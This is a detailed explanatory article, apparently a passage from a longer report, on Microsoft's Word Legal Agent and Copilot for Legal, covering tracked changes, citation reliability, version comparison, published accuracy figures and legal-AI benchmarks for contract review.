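One of Anthropic's general-purpose models probably did at least some of the Legal Agent's work, although Chauhan's post says the agent follows structured workflows "instead of relying on general AI models to interpret commands". A user could type an instruction in ordinary English and get a redrafted clause, which takes a language model. The tool also appeared only where an administrator had enabled Anthropic, according to Chris Menard Training. In its transparency document for the preview, Microsoft warned that outputs "reflect model training data" and may be fluent but legally incorrect. Chauhan's statement makes more sense if it means that a general model works inside a fixed procedure and doesn't write to the file by itself.

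In Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft turns up to its own fight with new Word Legal Agent*, an unnamed maker of drafting software welcomed this design as a way to reduce the risk from a model's variable output. The design reduces only the risk that the same instruction will produce different edits. Deterministic code will make the same edit every time it is instructed to replace "three (3)" with "twelve (12)" in clause 12. If the model proposes "six (6)", the retailer's fallback, on the next run, the code will insert that instead.

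Deterministic code can also make the same mistake every time. Suppose clause 8 requires "three (3) months' notice" to end the contract. If the model supplied only the words to replace and the code changed the first match, every run would lengthen the notice period instead of changing the liability cap. A competent design avoids this by attaching each edit to a particular place in the file, but the model must still find the right clause.

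A lawyer can't judge the legal quality of an edit from its appearance. A messy redline prompts a second look, but a clean two-word edit with a wrong number looks like the work of a careful colleague.

### When the counterparty has already changed the clause

Contracts under negotiation often arrive with tracked changes. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that the retailer wrote the first draft and set the cap at twelve months. The supplier has returned the file with "twelve (12)" deleted and "three (3)" inserted, both as tracked changes. The retailer wants to restore the twelve-month cap and can do so in two ways.

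It can reject the supplier's change, in which case Word restores "twelve (12)" as ordinary text and removes "three (3)". The lawyer has to reject both the deletion and the insertion, because Word stores them separately. Rejecting only the deletion produces "twelve (12) three (3) months", and rejecting only the insertion leaves no number once someone accepts the deletion.

The other way is to leave the supplier's change in place and add a new one on top. The format allows this, since a deletion can sit inside an insertion. The clause then contains three pieces of marked text:

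| Words | Status in the file |
|---|---|
| twelve (12) | deleted by the supplier |
| three (3) | inserted by the supplier, then deleted by the retailer |
| twelve (12) | inserted by the retailer |

Both methods propose the same cap, but they leave different records. After a rejection, clause 12 looks unedited in the file the supplier receives, with no sign that the supplier asked for three months or that the retailer refused. The supplier can find out by comparing the file with the one it sent, but otherwise it may overlook the refusal or suspect the retailer of hiding it. A new change on top of the old one keeps the whole exchange visible in the clause, with names and dates, but the clause becomes more cluttered with every round.

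The choice also affects what the supplier can do next.

| Supplier's next step | If the retailer rejected the change | If the retailer added a new change |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all changes in the clause | 12 months | 12 months |
| Reject only the retailer's changes | Nothing to reject, so 12 months | 3 months, still marked as the supplier's proposal |
| Reject all changes in the clause | 12 months | 12 months, as in the first draft |

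The difference is in the middle row. The supplier can restore its proposal with a couple of clicks if the new change was made on top of it, but has to retype it after a rejection. A lawyer who prefers the cleaner text can reject the change and add a comment such as "We have restored the 12-month cap" to record the refusal.

Microsoft says in the transparency documents for both releases that earlier tracked changes are kept separate from new proposals "so negotiation history is retained". Taken literally, this means adding a new change on top of an earlier one rather than rejecting the earlier one, which would remove part of the history. Chauhan's mention of "author-specific changes" also suggests that the software takes account of who made each change. Neither statement covers what happens when the supplier's edit and the new one affect the same words.

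The software must read such a clause correctly before editing it. White recommends accepting all tracked changes before any complex text processing, because this makes the text much simpler. In a negotiation, this is safe only on a temporary copy, since accepting the changes in the original would erase the record of them and concede the supplier's three months. The software must then transfer its edit from the copy to the right place in the original.

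Reading the clause with the changes rejected would be worse. The software would find a twelve-month cap, which meets the retailer's playbook, and would report no problem even though the supplier had cut that number. Microsoft's representation preserves tracked changes, so the information should be available, but Microsoft hasn't disclosed which version of the text the model receives.

### The claim that Claude for Word damaged files

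Anthropic offers a rival to the Legal Agent called Claude for Word, an add-in that can also redline contracts. On 1 May, the day after Microsoft's launch, Legal IT Insider wrote that Claude for Word "has reportedly been breaking Word's notoriously difficult document structure". The article gave no source or example and didn't specify the software version. It then quoted an unnamed legal software vendor, who said of Microsoft's description of its editing engine that "you could call this a silent dig at Claude". The vendor's comment is about Microsoft's marketing and doesn't show that Claude damaged any files.

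Two other companies describe related problems. MindStudio's *Claude in Microsoft Word* reports formatting errors that can corrupt a document's structure, but in files with many images or elaborate layouts, such as multi-column résumé templates, which few contracts resemble. Spellbook's *Claude for Word for Legal Professionals* is more relevant because it warns that legal templates with custom numbering may need manual repairs after a user accepts Claude's edits. However, Spellbook competes with Claude for Word, and its warning is tentative. The claim is plausible, since a clumsy edit would break numbering, but the published evidence for it is thin.

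Anthropic doesn't respond to the claim or describe a fix in its user guides. In April, when the add-in was still in beta, Anthropic already promised in *Use Claude for Word* that edits would preserve "surrounding styles, numbering, and formatting". A later version, from after general release, repeats the promise and adds that new text takes on the style, font and numbering of the text around it. It doesn't list formatting damage among the tool's limitations, though it advises against sending documents to a counterparty without human review.

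The Legal Agent preview's settings suggest that it ran on an Anthropic model. If it did, the two products may have used similar models. Any difference in how well they preserved a file would then come mainly from the software between the model and the document, the part Microsoft emphasised in April.

### Accepting one edit, all edits or an edit with a comment

A user of Copilot for Legal can accept or dismiss edits one at a time, or insert every edit from a playbook review with "Accept All". According to Microsoft, users kept about seven in ten suggestions during the preview.

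In the May demonstration by Chris Menard Training, the preview's buttons were labelled "Apply" and "Dismiss". The user could dismiss the unwanted suggestions and apply the rest together. Some edits also had an "Apply edit with comment" button. The user can explain in the comment why the retailer needs twelve months, so that the counterparty sees the reason for the change. When the trainer applied comments without edits, Word showed them under the trainer's name, like comments typed by hand. Microsoft's October guide doesn't mention a button for accepting an edit with a comment, although users can still add comments in Word.

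"Accept" has two meanings here. Accepting a suggestion in Copilot adds it to the contract as a tracked change, which is still a proposal. Accepting a tracked change with Word's review buttons makes it final and removes the marking. Confusing Copilot's "Accept All" with Word's command to accept all changes could be expensive, because Word's command also accepts the counterparty's edits. For example, if the supplier's edit lowering the cap to three months were still pending and the retailer had not yet countered it, one click would make the lower cap ordinary contract text.

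## How it answers questions and compares versions

Besides editing the contract, the retailer's lawyer has to answer questions about it before the retailer signs, such as when the retailer can leave, what the supplier has promised and what has changed since the last draft. The lawyer can ask either the Legal Agent or Copilot for Legal these questions in the Copilot sidebar, without a playbook.

### Asking about the contract

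In the preview, a user could ask about the whole contract or highlight a passage and ask only about that. Microsoft's October guide doesn't mention the second option. It describes a chat in which the user types a question and Copilot replies in a few moments with numbered citations. Clicking a number highlights the part of the contract that "Copilot referenced when generating its answer".

Microsoft advises against vague questions such as "What are the risks?" and suggests "What are the risks to the seller related to service delivery?" instead. The second question is better because it names a party and a subject.

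Whether a clause is a risk depends on the party. The three-month liability cap in the supplier's draft is a risk to the retailer but protects the supplier. If the question doesn't name a side, Copilot has to guess one, or it may mix both sides' concerns in one list. Naming a subject, such as service delivery, also narrows the answer. A thirty-page contract may contain dozens of risks, so a short answer to a vague question leaves most of them out. Only a few clauses deal with service delivery, so a user can read them all to check the answer.

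Very broad questions can also produce false alarms. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted errors in copies of real contracts and asked language models whether a document contained any discrepancies, yes or no. On one of the two sets of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered copies, but about half of its alarms were false. The models were small and are now old, and the test did not compare broad questions with narrower ones, so it supports Microsoft's advice only indirectly.

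A narrow question has a drawback too, since the answer about service delivery won't cover a fee for hiring away the supplier's staff. A lawyer who doesn't know the contract can start with a broad question to see which subjects come up, then ask about each one separately.

As with edits, it helps to ask for one thing at a time. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which covers question answering on scientific documents, reports that questions about several values often got partial answers, even when the system had found the right figure or table. "When can the supplier raise the price, and by how much?" is safer as two questions. If the answer depends on the governing law, the user should name it, because Copilot doesn't consider jurisdiction by default.

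### Finding risks and obligations without a playbook

Chauhan said in April that the preview could spot risks and obligations, and Microsoft's notice to administrators also listed non-standard clauses. Obligations are the easiest of these for a lawyer to check because they are in the text. If Copilot lists a duty to send monthly reports, the lawyer can click the citation and read the sentence. Risks are harder to check because they are judgements about what might go wrong. Calling a clause non-standard requires a standard, which without a playbook is again what the model treats as a typical contract, unless the user supplies another.

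Lists of obligations can still have gaps. A sentence such as "This Agreement renews for a year unless the Retailer objects by 1 November" doesn't require anyone to act, but a retailer that missed the date would owe another year's fees. Copilot for Legal has a skill that builds a tracker of obligations and key dates, and a lawyer testing it might first check whether the tracker includes deadlines like this one.

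Missing clauses are harder, because Copilot has no passage to cite. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested language models on 58 scenarios, each applied to ten contracts. For each of the 580 decisions, a model had to say whether the contract covered a claim, denied it or did not address the situation, and support its answer with a clause or excerpt. The models often treated situations that a contract did not address as denials. In the retailer's case, if the contract doesn't mention price increases, the accurate answer is that it doesn't address them. "The supplier may not raise the price" would be a legal conclusion, which may be wrong.

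### What a citation establishes

Citations save the lawyer a lot of scrolling by showing where to start reading, but they don't mean that Copilot interpreted the passage correctly or that no other clause matters.

Suppose the retailer's lawyer asks, "When can we end this contract?" Copilot answers, "At any time, on three months' notice," and cites clause 8. The lawyer clicks the number and reads:

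> Either party may end this Agreement at any time by giving three (3) months' notice.

The citation is correct, and so is the summary of clause 8. But clause 24, under the heading "Launch discount", adds:

> Despite clause 8, the Retailer may not end this Agreement before the second anniversary of its start.

If the retailer gives notice after six months, it expects to pay for three more, or $60,000. It actually owes fees for eighteen more months, or $360,000, which the lawyer could not have known from the highlighted passage alone.

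Copilot's answer would be incomplete under a stricter test. The test questions in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) require the whole chain of provisions that refer to one another, so one correct link is not enough. For the retailer's contract, that means citing clauses 8 and 24 together.

Searching the contract for "clause 8" would find this exception, but it would miss the conflict if clause 24 said only "The minimum term is two years", which also contradicts a right to leave at any time. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on contradictions in organisations' policies, notes that two clauses can clash over a number or a procedure without using opposing words. Copilot's cross-reference check probably wouldn't help with either wording of clause 24, since it looks for broken or unclear references. A better follow-up is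 to ask whether any other clause limits the retailer's right to leave early.

Copilot can also misread the passage it cites. Microsoft warns of possible inaccuracies with citations but doesn't publish an error rate. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations in answers from ten models that search the web, using another language model as the judge. It found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their sources, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Some distortions were subtle, such as a dropped qualifier, but most of the failed citations had no support in the source at all. The rate for a contract may well be lower, because Copilot works from an open document instead of web search results. Still, a dropped qualifier is a serious error in a contract. For example, if Copilot left "after the second year" out of "may end this Agreement after the second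 year", a reader could think the right applied from the start.

A citation also may not show how the model reached its answer, although Microsoft's wording implies that it does. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the answer, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. They gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs to see what made it add a citation. The decision depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document.

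Larger models may work differently, and Microsoft hasn't explained how Copilot generates its citations. For a lawyer who reads the cited clause, whether it supports the answer matters more than whether the model used it. But part of the answer may come from what contracts usually provide rather than from the highlighted text.

### Two ways to compare drafts

"Comparing versions" can mean a text comparison or a language model's account of the changes. For a text comparison, an ordinary program lines up two files and marks every word that differs. Word's Compare feature has done this for years, showing the differences as tracked changes in a new document. It shows every change but explains none of them, and it marks a corrected comma the same way as a lower liability cap. A language model can explain what changed and why it matters, but it may leave out a change.

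A lawyer needs the text comparison because tracked changes show only the edits made with tracking on. A counterparty may hide an edit on purpose, but it can also accept its own changes before sending the file or forget to turn tracking back on.

Suppose the supplier has agreed to a cap of twelve months' Fees, and clause 1 defines "Fees" as "all charges under this Agreement". The retailer sends what it hopes is the final draft. The supplier returns it with one tracked change, cutting the time to pay invoices from 60 days to 30, but has also changed "all charges" in clause 1 to "the subscription charge" without tracking the edit. As in the earlier example of a narrow definition, this reduces the cap from $240,000 to $168,000, although the wording of clause 12 is unchanged.

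| What the lawyer checks | Payment deadline | Definition of "Fees" |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes in the returned file | Marked | Not marked |
| Text comparison with the file the retailer sent | Marked | Marked |
| Language model's account of both files | Probably explained | Perhaps explained, perhaps missed |

The language model could be the most useful of the three here if it connects clause 1 with clause 12 and works out that the cap has fallen, which a text comparison never does. But small edits in long documents are difficult for such systems. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes the problem for statutes: consecutive versions are nearly identical, the text is far longer than the edit, and without a list of changes the software has to recover each one from the two texts. The same is true of a contract returned without tracked changes. The system in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management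 with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) did poorly on revisions such as a larger budget or a moved milestone date, which a lawyer needs to catch.

For the text comparison, the retailer's lawyer should compare the returned draft with the one the retailer sent, not with an older copy in the same folder. Word treats any pending tracked changes as accepted for the comparison and labels all the differences with a single name, so the lawyer should keep the returned file as a record of who proposed what.

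### What the preview could compare

Microsoft promised version comparison from the start but explained very little about it. In April, Chauhan wrote that the Legal Agent "compares versions to spot risks and obligations", and the preview's transparency document repeated this almost word for word. The user guide had no step for adding a second file to the chat. The only comparison mentioned in the notices to administrators was between clauses and playbooks.

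"Versions" may have meant the earlier and later wording inside a single file with tracked changes, which the preview could work with. The preview may also have been able to compare separate files in a way the guide doesn't describe. Microsoft's documents don't show that the Legal Agent ran a word-by-word comparison, and a lawyer using the preview had no good reason to skip Word's own comparison tool.

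### What the October release added

In Copilot for Legal, the user can click a plus button in the chat to add documents from their computer or Microsoft 365. Copilot uses these and the open contract to answer questions, so the retailer's lawyer can add the previous draft and ask what the supplier changed. The guide describes this as reasoning over the documents, which suggests that the answer is a language model's description of the changes, not the output of a text comparison. Microsoft also suggests asking ordinary Copilot in Word to compare two agreements and list the results in a table, including subjects that only one of them covers.

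The release also has several skills for comparing and checking contracts. The descriptions below follow Microsoft's transparency document, and the examples are invented.

| Skill | What it does | What it might find for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize redlines | Explains each tracked change, its impact and who benefits | The shorter payment deadline favours the supplier |
| Compare against agreed terms | Highlights departures from the agreed commercial terms | The draft charges $22,000 a month instead of $20,000 |
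| Compare key terms | Compares terms across documents | Two other suppliers offer a higher liability cap |
| Check defined terms | Finds problems with definitions and suggests fixes | The contract uses "Service Credits" without defining it |
| Check cross-references | Finds broken or unclear references and suggests fixes | Clause 19 refers to a clause that no longer exists |
| Analyze related contracts | Identifies how contracts interact and which terms remain in force | A later amendment has replaced clause 12 |

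A sample prompt from April, quoted by Artificial Lawyer, already asked ordinary Copilot to go through the unresolved tracked changes and comments and put a short "Review Summary" at the top of the document. The new redline summary skill also assesses who benefits from the changes, which is sometimes a matter of opinion. For example, a longer notice period helps whichever side wants the contract to continue, and which side that is may change during the contract.

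Microsoft describes the skill as covering tracked changes, so an accurate summary of the supplier's file could still omit the new definition of "Fees". The lawyer can probably solve this by first running Word's Compare, which shows every difference as a tracked change, and then asking for a summary of the result. Microsoft doesn't describe combining the two, but doing so would give the language model a complete list of differences to explain.

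Comparing a contract with the agreed terms can catch mistakes that comparing drafts would miss. If the first draft had the wrong price and nobody changed it, every draft would show the same price. Only a check against the original deal, perhaps recorded in an email or a term sheet, would reveal the extra $2,000 a month.

The related-contracts skill deals with agreements that the parties have amended over several years. An answer based only on the original contract could cite clause 12 correctly but give a cap that an amendment has replaced. Copilot can look for context in an organisation's emails and documents through Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding relevant material across Microsoft 365. The guide doesn't explain when Copilot runs this search during a chat about an open contract, so a user who knows about an amendment should add it by hand.

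## How accurate the suggestions are

When Microsoft released Copilot for Legal in October 2026, it published a few figures on the Legal Agent's performance in the preview. They show that people used the tool and kept most of its suggestions, but they don't measure how often a suggestion was legally right or how many problems the tool missed. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have measured either. The training video from May demonstrated the tool on one sample contract, with no list of known problems to compare the results against. The best evidence so far comes from tests of other AI systems on similar work.

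### What Microsoft's figures can show

Ambrogi reports that more than 1,800 preview users generated nearly 100,000 edits between April and October and kept about seven in ten of the suggestions. In Microsoft's internal evaluations, the edits scored above 90% for fluency, 95% for conciseness and 85% for relevance. Microsoft did not release results from an independent legal benchmark, which would let outsiders compare the agent with other systems.

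Use of the tool appears to have been light. The 100,000 edits average about 55 for each of the 1,800 users over five and a half months, or two to three a week. A few lawyers may have used the tool every day while many tried it once, and customers outside the United States had access for only four months.

Microsoft hasn't defined "kept". It could mean that the lawyer accepted the suggestion in the Copilot sidebar, or that the wording was still in the contract when the lawyer finished. If a lawyer clicks "Accept All" and then rejects half of the tracked changes in Word, all the suggestions count as kept under the first definition, but only half do under the second.

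The total may also mix easy edits with hard ones. If a user types "Change the notice period to 60 days" and Copilot does so, the user will nearly always keep the edit. Finding the clauses that break the playbook is much harder for Copilot. If, for example, 60,000 of the 100,000 edits followed direct instructions and users kept 90% of those, an overall rate of seven in ten would mean they kept only 40% of the other 40,000. Microsoft hasn't published the actual split.

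The quality scores are even harder to interpret because Microsoft hasn't said how it defined the three qualities, how many contracts were in the sample or what type they were, or whether lawyers or a language model did the grading. The relevance score could mean that more than 85 in 100 edits were relevant, or that the average edit scored more than 85 out of 100.

An edit can be fluent, concise and relevant but still wrong. In the ordinary sense of those words, such an edit reads well, changes little text and deals with the right subject. If Copilot raised the retailer's liability cap from three months' fees to six, the edit would be all three, but it would concede the twelve months that the playbook asks for first.

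Fluent wording is a poor guide to accuracy, as Microsoft warns in the transparency document for Copilot for Legal. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tested small, inexpensive language models by having them draft contract clauses and rating each clause's legal risk on a five-level scale. Many clauses looked professional, but 36.3% were rated level 3, for ambiguous or risky wording, and another 22.9% were rated level 4. Microsoft's tool may well use stronger models, so these rates don't carry over to it.

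### Why kept edits say nothing about missed clauses

Researchers usually measure this kind of work by precision, the share of flagged problems that are real, and recall, the share of real problems that the tool flags. Low precision wastes a lawyer's time on false alarms, but low recall is more dangerous because the lawyer may sign a contract with bad clauses that nobody pointed out.

Suppose a lawyer tries two hypothetical tools on a contract with 20 problem clauses. Each suggested edit concerns a different clause, and the lawyer keeps only the edits that fix a real problem.

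| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits suggested | 10 | 20 |
| Edits kept | 7 | 14 |
| Share of edits kept | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 35% | 70% |
| Problem clauses missed | 13 | 6 |

The makers of both tools could truthfully advertise that users keep seven in ten suggestions, although Tool A misses more than twice as many problems as Tool B.

The share of kept edits equals precision here only because the lawyer judges every edit correctly. If only five of Tool A's ten edits fixed real problems, and the lawyer kept those five plus two others by mistake, the share kept would still be 70%, but precision would be 50% and recall 25%. A lawyer may also dismiss a good edit because the client has already conceded the point.

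Microsoft can't work out recall, the share of problem clauses the tool finds, from usage data alone, because a missed clause produces no suggestion to click on. Measuring it requires someone to read the contracts independently, list the problems and compare the list with the tool's results. Microsoft may have done this internally, but it has published no recall figure.

### The failures Microsoft lists

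Besides fluent but wrong law, faulty citations, missed clauses or misapplied playbooks in long documents, and no regard for jurisdiction by default, Microsoft's transparency document for Copilot for Legal lists these limitations:

- Copilot may miss nuance.
- It may not reflect recent changes in the law.
- It works best in English, and Microsoft tested the legal skills mainly in US English.
- Information from outside services connected to Copilot may be wrong or incomplete.

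Microsoft doesn't say how often any of these problems occur, so a customer can't tell whether Copilot misses one relevant clause in ten or one in a thousand. Most of them also appear in the preview's document, so Microsoft evidently did not consider them solved after six months of use.

Microsoft has softened its warning about live legal databases. In the preview's document, it stated that the tool's output did not incorporate them, but it changed this to "may not" in the October version, probably because partner plugins now connect Copilot to legal research services. The warning about outside services is new, probably for the same reason.

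Jurisdiction can affect even a simple playbook rule. A company's employment playbook might require a clause that stops departing staff from joining a competitor. Such a clause can be enforceable in some American states but is generally void in California, so Copilot could apply the rule exactly as written and add an unenforceable clause to a Californian contract.

Microsoft sells the legal skills worldwide but hasn't published separate results for other languages. The paper *XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) gives some idea of how a recent model handles contracts in Japanese. Each AI model in the test was given clauses from official model contracts and had to identify the risks to the client, list points to negotiate and revise the clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* checked the answers against three to six points per clause from the official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of these points, and the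 freely available models covered 17% to 27%.

Opus 5.5 graded the answers, including its own. Many of the points were specific to start-ups, such as a later stock market listing, and a competent reviewer might not raise them without being asked. The test had no English version, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the language.

### How well models find clauses and errors

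*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 real commercial contracts. The 4,128 questions covered 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and licences. The model had to copy out the relevant passage or reply "no related clause", which was the right answer to about 70% of the questions. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training had marked the correct passages under the supervision of experienced lawyers.

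The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Liu and colleagues also report F2, a version that gives recall more weight. The precision and recall below follow from those two scores.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong "no related clause" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 70% | 0.644 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 69% | 0.641 | 7.1% |
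| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 62% | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 71% | 0.497 | 1.1% |

The scoring gave no credit to a model that copied out only part of a marked passage, so the recall figures understate how often it found the right part of the contract. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never labeled an existing clause as missing, but it often produced text for clauses that the contract didn't contain. The second kind of error may be less of a problem for a lawyer who reads every result.

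Many of the questions in *ContractEval* only require a model to find something in a contract, although the paper describes the task as identifying legal risk. Finding the liability cap is easier than deciding whether the retailer should accept it. The models tested date from mid-2025, and developers have replaced them several times since.

The NDA tests by Malik and colleagues are closer to a playbook review. When they gave GPT-4.1 only the playbook text and the contract, an average of 31% of the violations it flagged were real (precision), and it found 68% of the real violations (recall) across the five contracts. Their system, which breaks each rule into small questions, reached 68% precision and 81% recall with the same model.

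In a smaller test, Claude Cowork's F1 score was 65.4 out of 100 with Opus 4.6 and 52.6 with Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model.

Careful users would probably not have kept seven in ten of Copilot's suggestions if its precision were as low as 31%, so Copilot may be much more precise than GPT-4.1 was with a plain request. But direct instructions may also have raised Microsoft's figure, and some users may have accepted edits they didn't need.

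Lawyers also read a contract one last time before signing, to catch mistakes such as a wrong cross-reference or a defined term used incorrectly. *ContractScrub*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested language models on this work with contracts that experienced lawyers had prepared by hand. The test has 3,014 items in 44 contracts and covers nine categories of error, according to *Thomson* (2026), which also uses it. A model's score is its average recall across the categories.

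Only one of the leading models scored above 0.60, so the others missed at least 40% of the errors in an average category. This was surprising because the work is tedious but requires little legal judgement, and the same models did well on general tests of long documents. Copilot's skills for checking defined terms and cross-references might do better because each looks for only one kind of error, but Microsoft hasn't published results for them.

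### How well models redline

RedlineBench is the test most similar to the Legal Agent's work. Micro1, which supplies training data for AI models, built it with the law firm Crosby. The test simulates three negotiations between a small software company and much larger customers, each with four rounds of redlines. In each round, the model receives the contract as a Word file, its side's playbook and a description of the deal, and must return an edited Word file. Attorneys redlined the same contracts and wrote criteria for a good redline at each stage. Three language models then voted on whether each answer met those criteria.

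| Model | Overall score | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55–59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 54–59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 51–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50–59% |

In the first round, the model has to decide what to change in a draft that nobody has marked up. The retailer's lawyer has the same job when the supplier's draft arrives. All four models did worst in this round, even though it was the one where the attorneys agreed most about what mattered. In later rounds, the other side's edits show the model which clauses are in dispute.

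The models also conceded too much when responding to the other side's edits. They met the criterion 80% to 99% of the time when the attorneys had accepted an edit, but only 6% to 50% of the time when the attorneys had pushed back. The instructions in one scenario described the deal as one the company had to win, which may justify some of the concessions, but the models also conceded too much in the other two scenarios.

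If the supplier had cut the liability cap from twelve months to three, a model working for the retailer might well leave the cut in place. A playbook doesn't fully solve this, since the models in RedlineBench had one too. Microsoft's procedure might still help if it makes the model compare each clause with a specific rule before deciding.

The models also changed more text than they needed to. The attorneys' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 for Fable 5 to 518 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Legal Agent may have an advantage here, because Microsoft designed its editing software to make small changes. The agent's conciseness score of more than 95% is consistent with that.

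In RedlineBench, the attorneys made about 30 edits to a contract in a single round, so the average preview user's 55 edits would be less than two rounds of work on one contract. Microsoft may count edits differently, for instance by counting several small changes to a clause as one.

GPT-5.5's score of 50.5% means that it met about half of the attorneys' criteria, weighted by how important they considered each one, not that half of its edits were wrong. Two good lawyers can redline the same contract differently, so an attorney marked against another attorney's criteria might also fall well short of 100%, but micro1 doesn't report such a score. micro1 also has a commercial interest in the result, because a large gap between models and attorneys suggests that developers need more training data from experts.

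The four models are no longer the newest. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and in September 2026 OpenAI released Astra for Law, which runs on a GPT-6 model. Either might score much higher. The Japanese test is the only one here that includes Opus 5.5, and it uses single clauses instead of whole negotiations.

### Comparisons with lawyers

A tool that misses some problems may still be useful if lawyers miss more. The best-known comparison of legal AI tools with lawyers is a study published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that a control group of lawyers and four legal AI products carried out tasks based on work from large American law firms. Vals AI's software compared the answers with model answers in a blind assessment, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes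 Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

The lawyers scored 79.7% on redlining, one of the seven tasks, which was higher than any AI tool's score, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Harvey, a legal AI product, beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents and at summarising. Overall, the AI tools did better than the lawyers on easy cases and worse on complex ones.

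That result is almost two years old, and Microsoft was not among the companies tested. The follow-up study described in Vals AI's *Industry Reports* tested legal research with 200 questions on American law, so it doesn't show whether AI tools have caught up at redlining.

By September 2025, some AI tools were drafting contracts more reliably than lawyers. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project that compares legal AI tools, gave 30 real drafting tasks to lawyers and 13 AI tools. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best individual lawyer reached 70%.

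The two studies are compatible because they test different tasks. Someone drafting a clause from instructions already knows what it should achieve, while a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with somebody else's text. The drafting study does show that lawyers' own work is a modest standard for comparison, at least for first drafts.

Legal software companies have run their own comparisons. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) concluded that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* reports that Ivo's product beat Claude in Ivo's test on 19 contracts. Both companies sell specialised alternatives, so neither result is independent.

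### Uber's own redlining tool

Uber has published accuracy and speed figures for a similar tool that its lawyers use on real contracts. FORSMILE's *UberのAI契約レビュー「Legal Redlining Agent」* (2026) summarises in Japanese an 8 October post on Uber's engineering blog. Uber's tool is also a Word add-in, but does a narrower job. It reads the counterparty's tracked changes and suggests whether to accept, reject or modify each one. It also drafts a comment and flags clauses that need a closer look. A lawyer decides on every suggestion.

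Uber reports that average contract review time fell by more than 20% and that the AI's decisions are 91% accurate. It doesn't explain how it measured the accuracy, how many decisions it checked or what it compared them with. It also doesn't say what period or type of contract the time saving covers.

The 91% is hard to judge without knowing how often Uber's lawyers accept a change. If they accept 85 of every 100 edits from counterparties, a program that always answered "accept" would be 85% accurate but would never stop a bad edit. The most useful figure would be the share of the lawyers' rejected edits that the tool also rejected. The models in RedlineBench did worst on this kind of decision.

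Uber's account of its early problems is more informative than its accuracy figure. The first version of its tool searched the company's playbook for relevant guidance. It often failed to find the right passage, used the wrong tone and couldn't handle situations that the playbook didn't cover. Uber then began storing its lawyers' decisions, along with their comments and final wording, and now has thousands. For each new edit, the tool retrieves about 20 similar decisions and keeps those that fit the counterparty's intention.

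Recent decisions count for more than old ones. With the current half-life of 365 days, a decision from two years ago has a quarter of the weight of one made today. This keeps the advice closer to the company's present position, but if lawyers repeatedly made the same mistake, the tool would follow that example too. For terms that Uber never negotiates, the tool uses deterministic rules instead of relying on the language model.

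Microsoft's guide to Copilot for Legal doesn't describe a comparable method for learning from the edits users accept or dismiss. If Copilot has no such method, it may suggest the same unwanted change in every contract until someone corrects the playbook.

### How a legal department could measure accuracy itself

A legal department can estimate recall itself using contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed thoroughly. It would run Copilot on the original drafts, without the lawyers' edits or comments, and count how many of the known problems Copilot flags. Any edits or comments left in the drafts would reveal those problems to Copilot.

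A small test measures Copilot's accuracy only roughly. If Copilot finds 14 of 20 known problems, its measured recall is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If it finds 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. Even a test with 200 problems from one kind of contract is weak evidence of how Copilot will do on another, so a department that tests it on short NDAs should test it again before relying on it for long software agreements.

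## Where the contract text goes and what records remain

When the retailer's lawyer asks Copilot about the liability cap, Word sends the question and text from the contract to Microsoft's online service. The service passes them to a language model, which may run on another company's computers. The lawyer has a professional duty to keep the client's affairs confidential, and the retailer may have promised the supplier to keep the draft secret. The lawyer and the retailer therefore need to know where the text goes and who could obtain the records later.

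### From the Word window to the model and back

Microsoft hasn't published a separate data path for the legal tools, but they run inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft describes that path in four steps:

1. The user types a prompt in Word.
2. Copilot makes the prompt more specific, can add text from files or other material in the organisation's Microsoft 365 account, and sends the result to a language model.
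3. Copilot checks the model's reply for security, compliance, privacy and harmful content. It may also look up more material and prepare commands for Word.
4. Word shows the answer or suggested edit to the user.

In a playbook review, the playbook is presumably sent the same way as the contract, since Copilot has to turn it into rules. A playbook can be more sensitive than the contract, because the supplier already has the draft but doesn't know that the retailer would settle for a cap of six months' fees.

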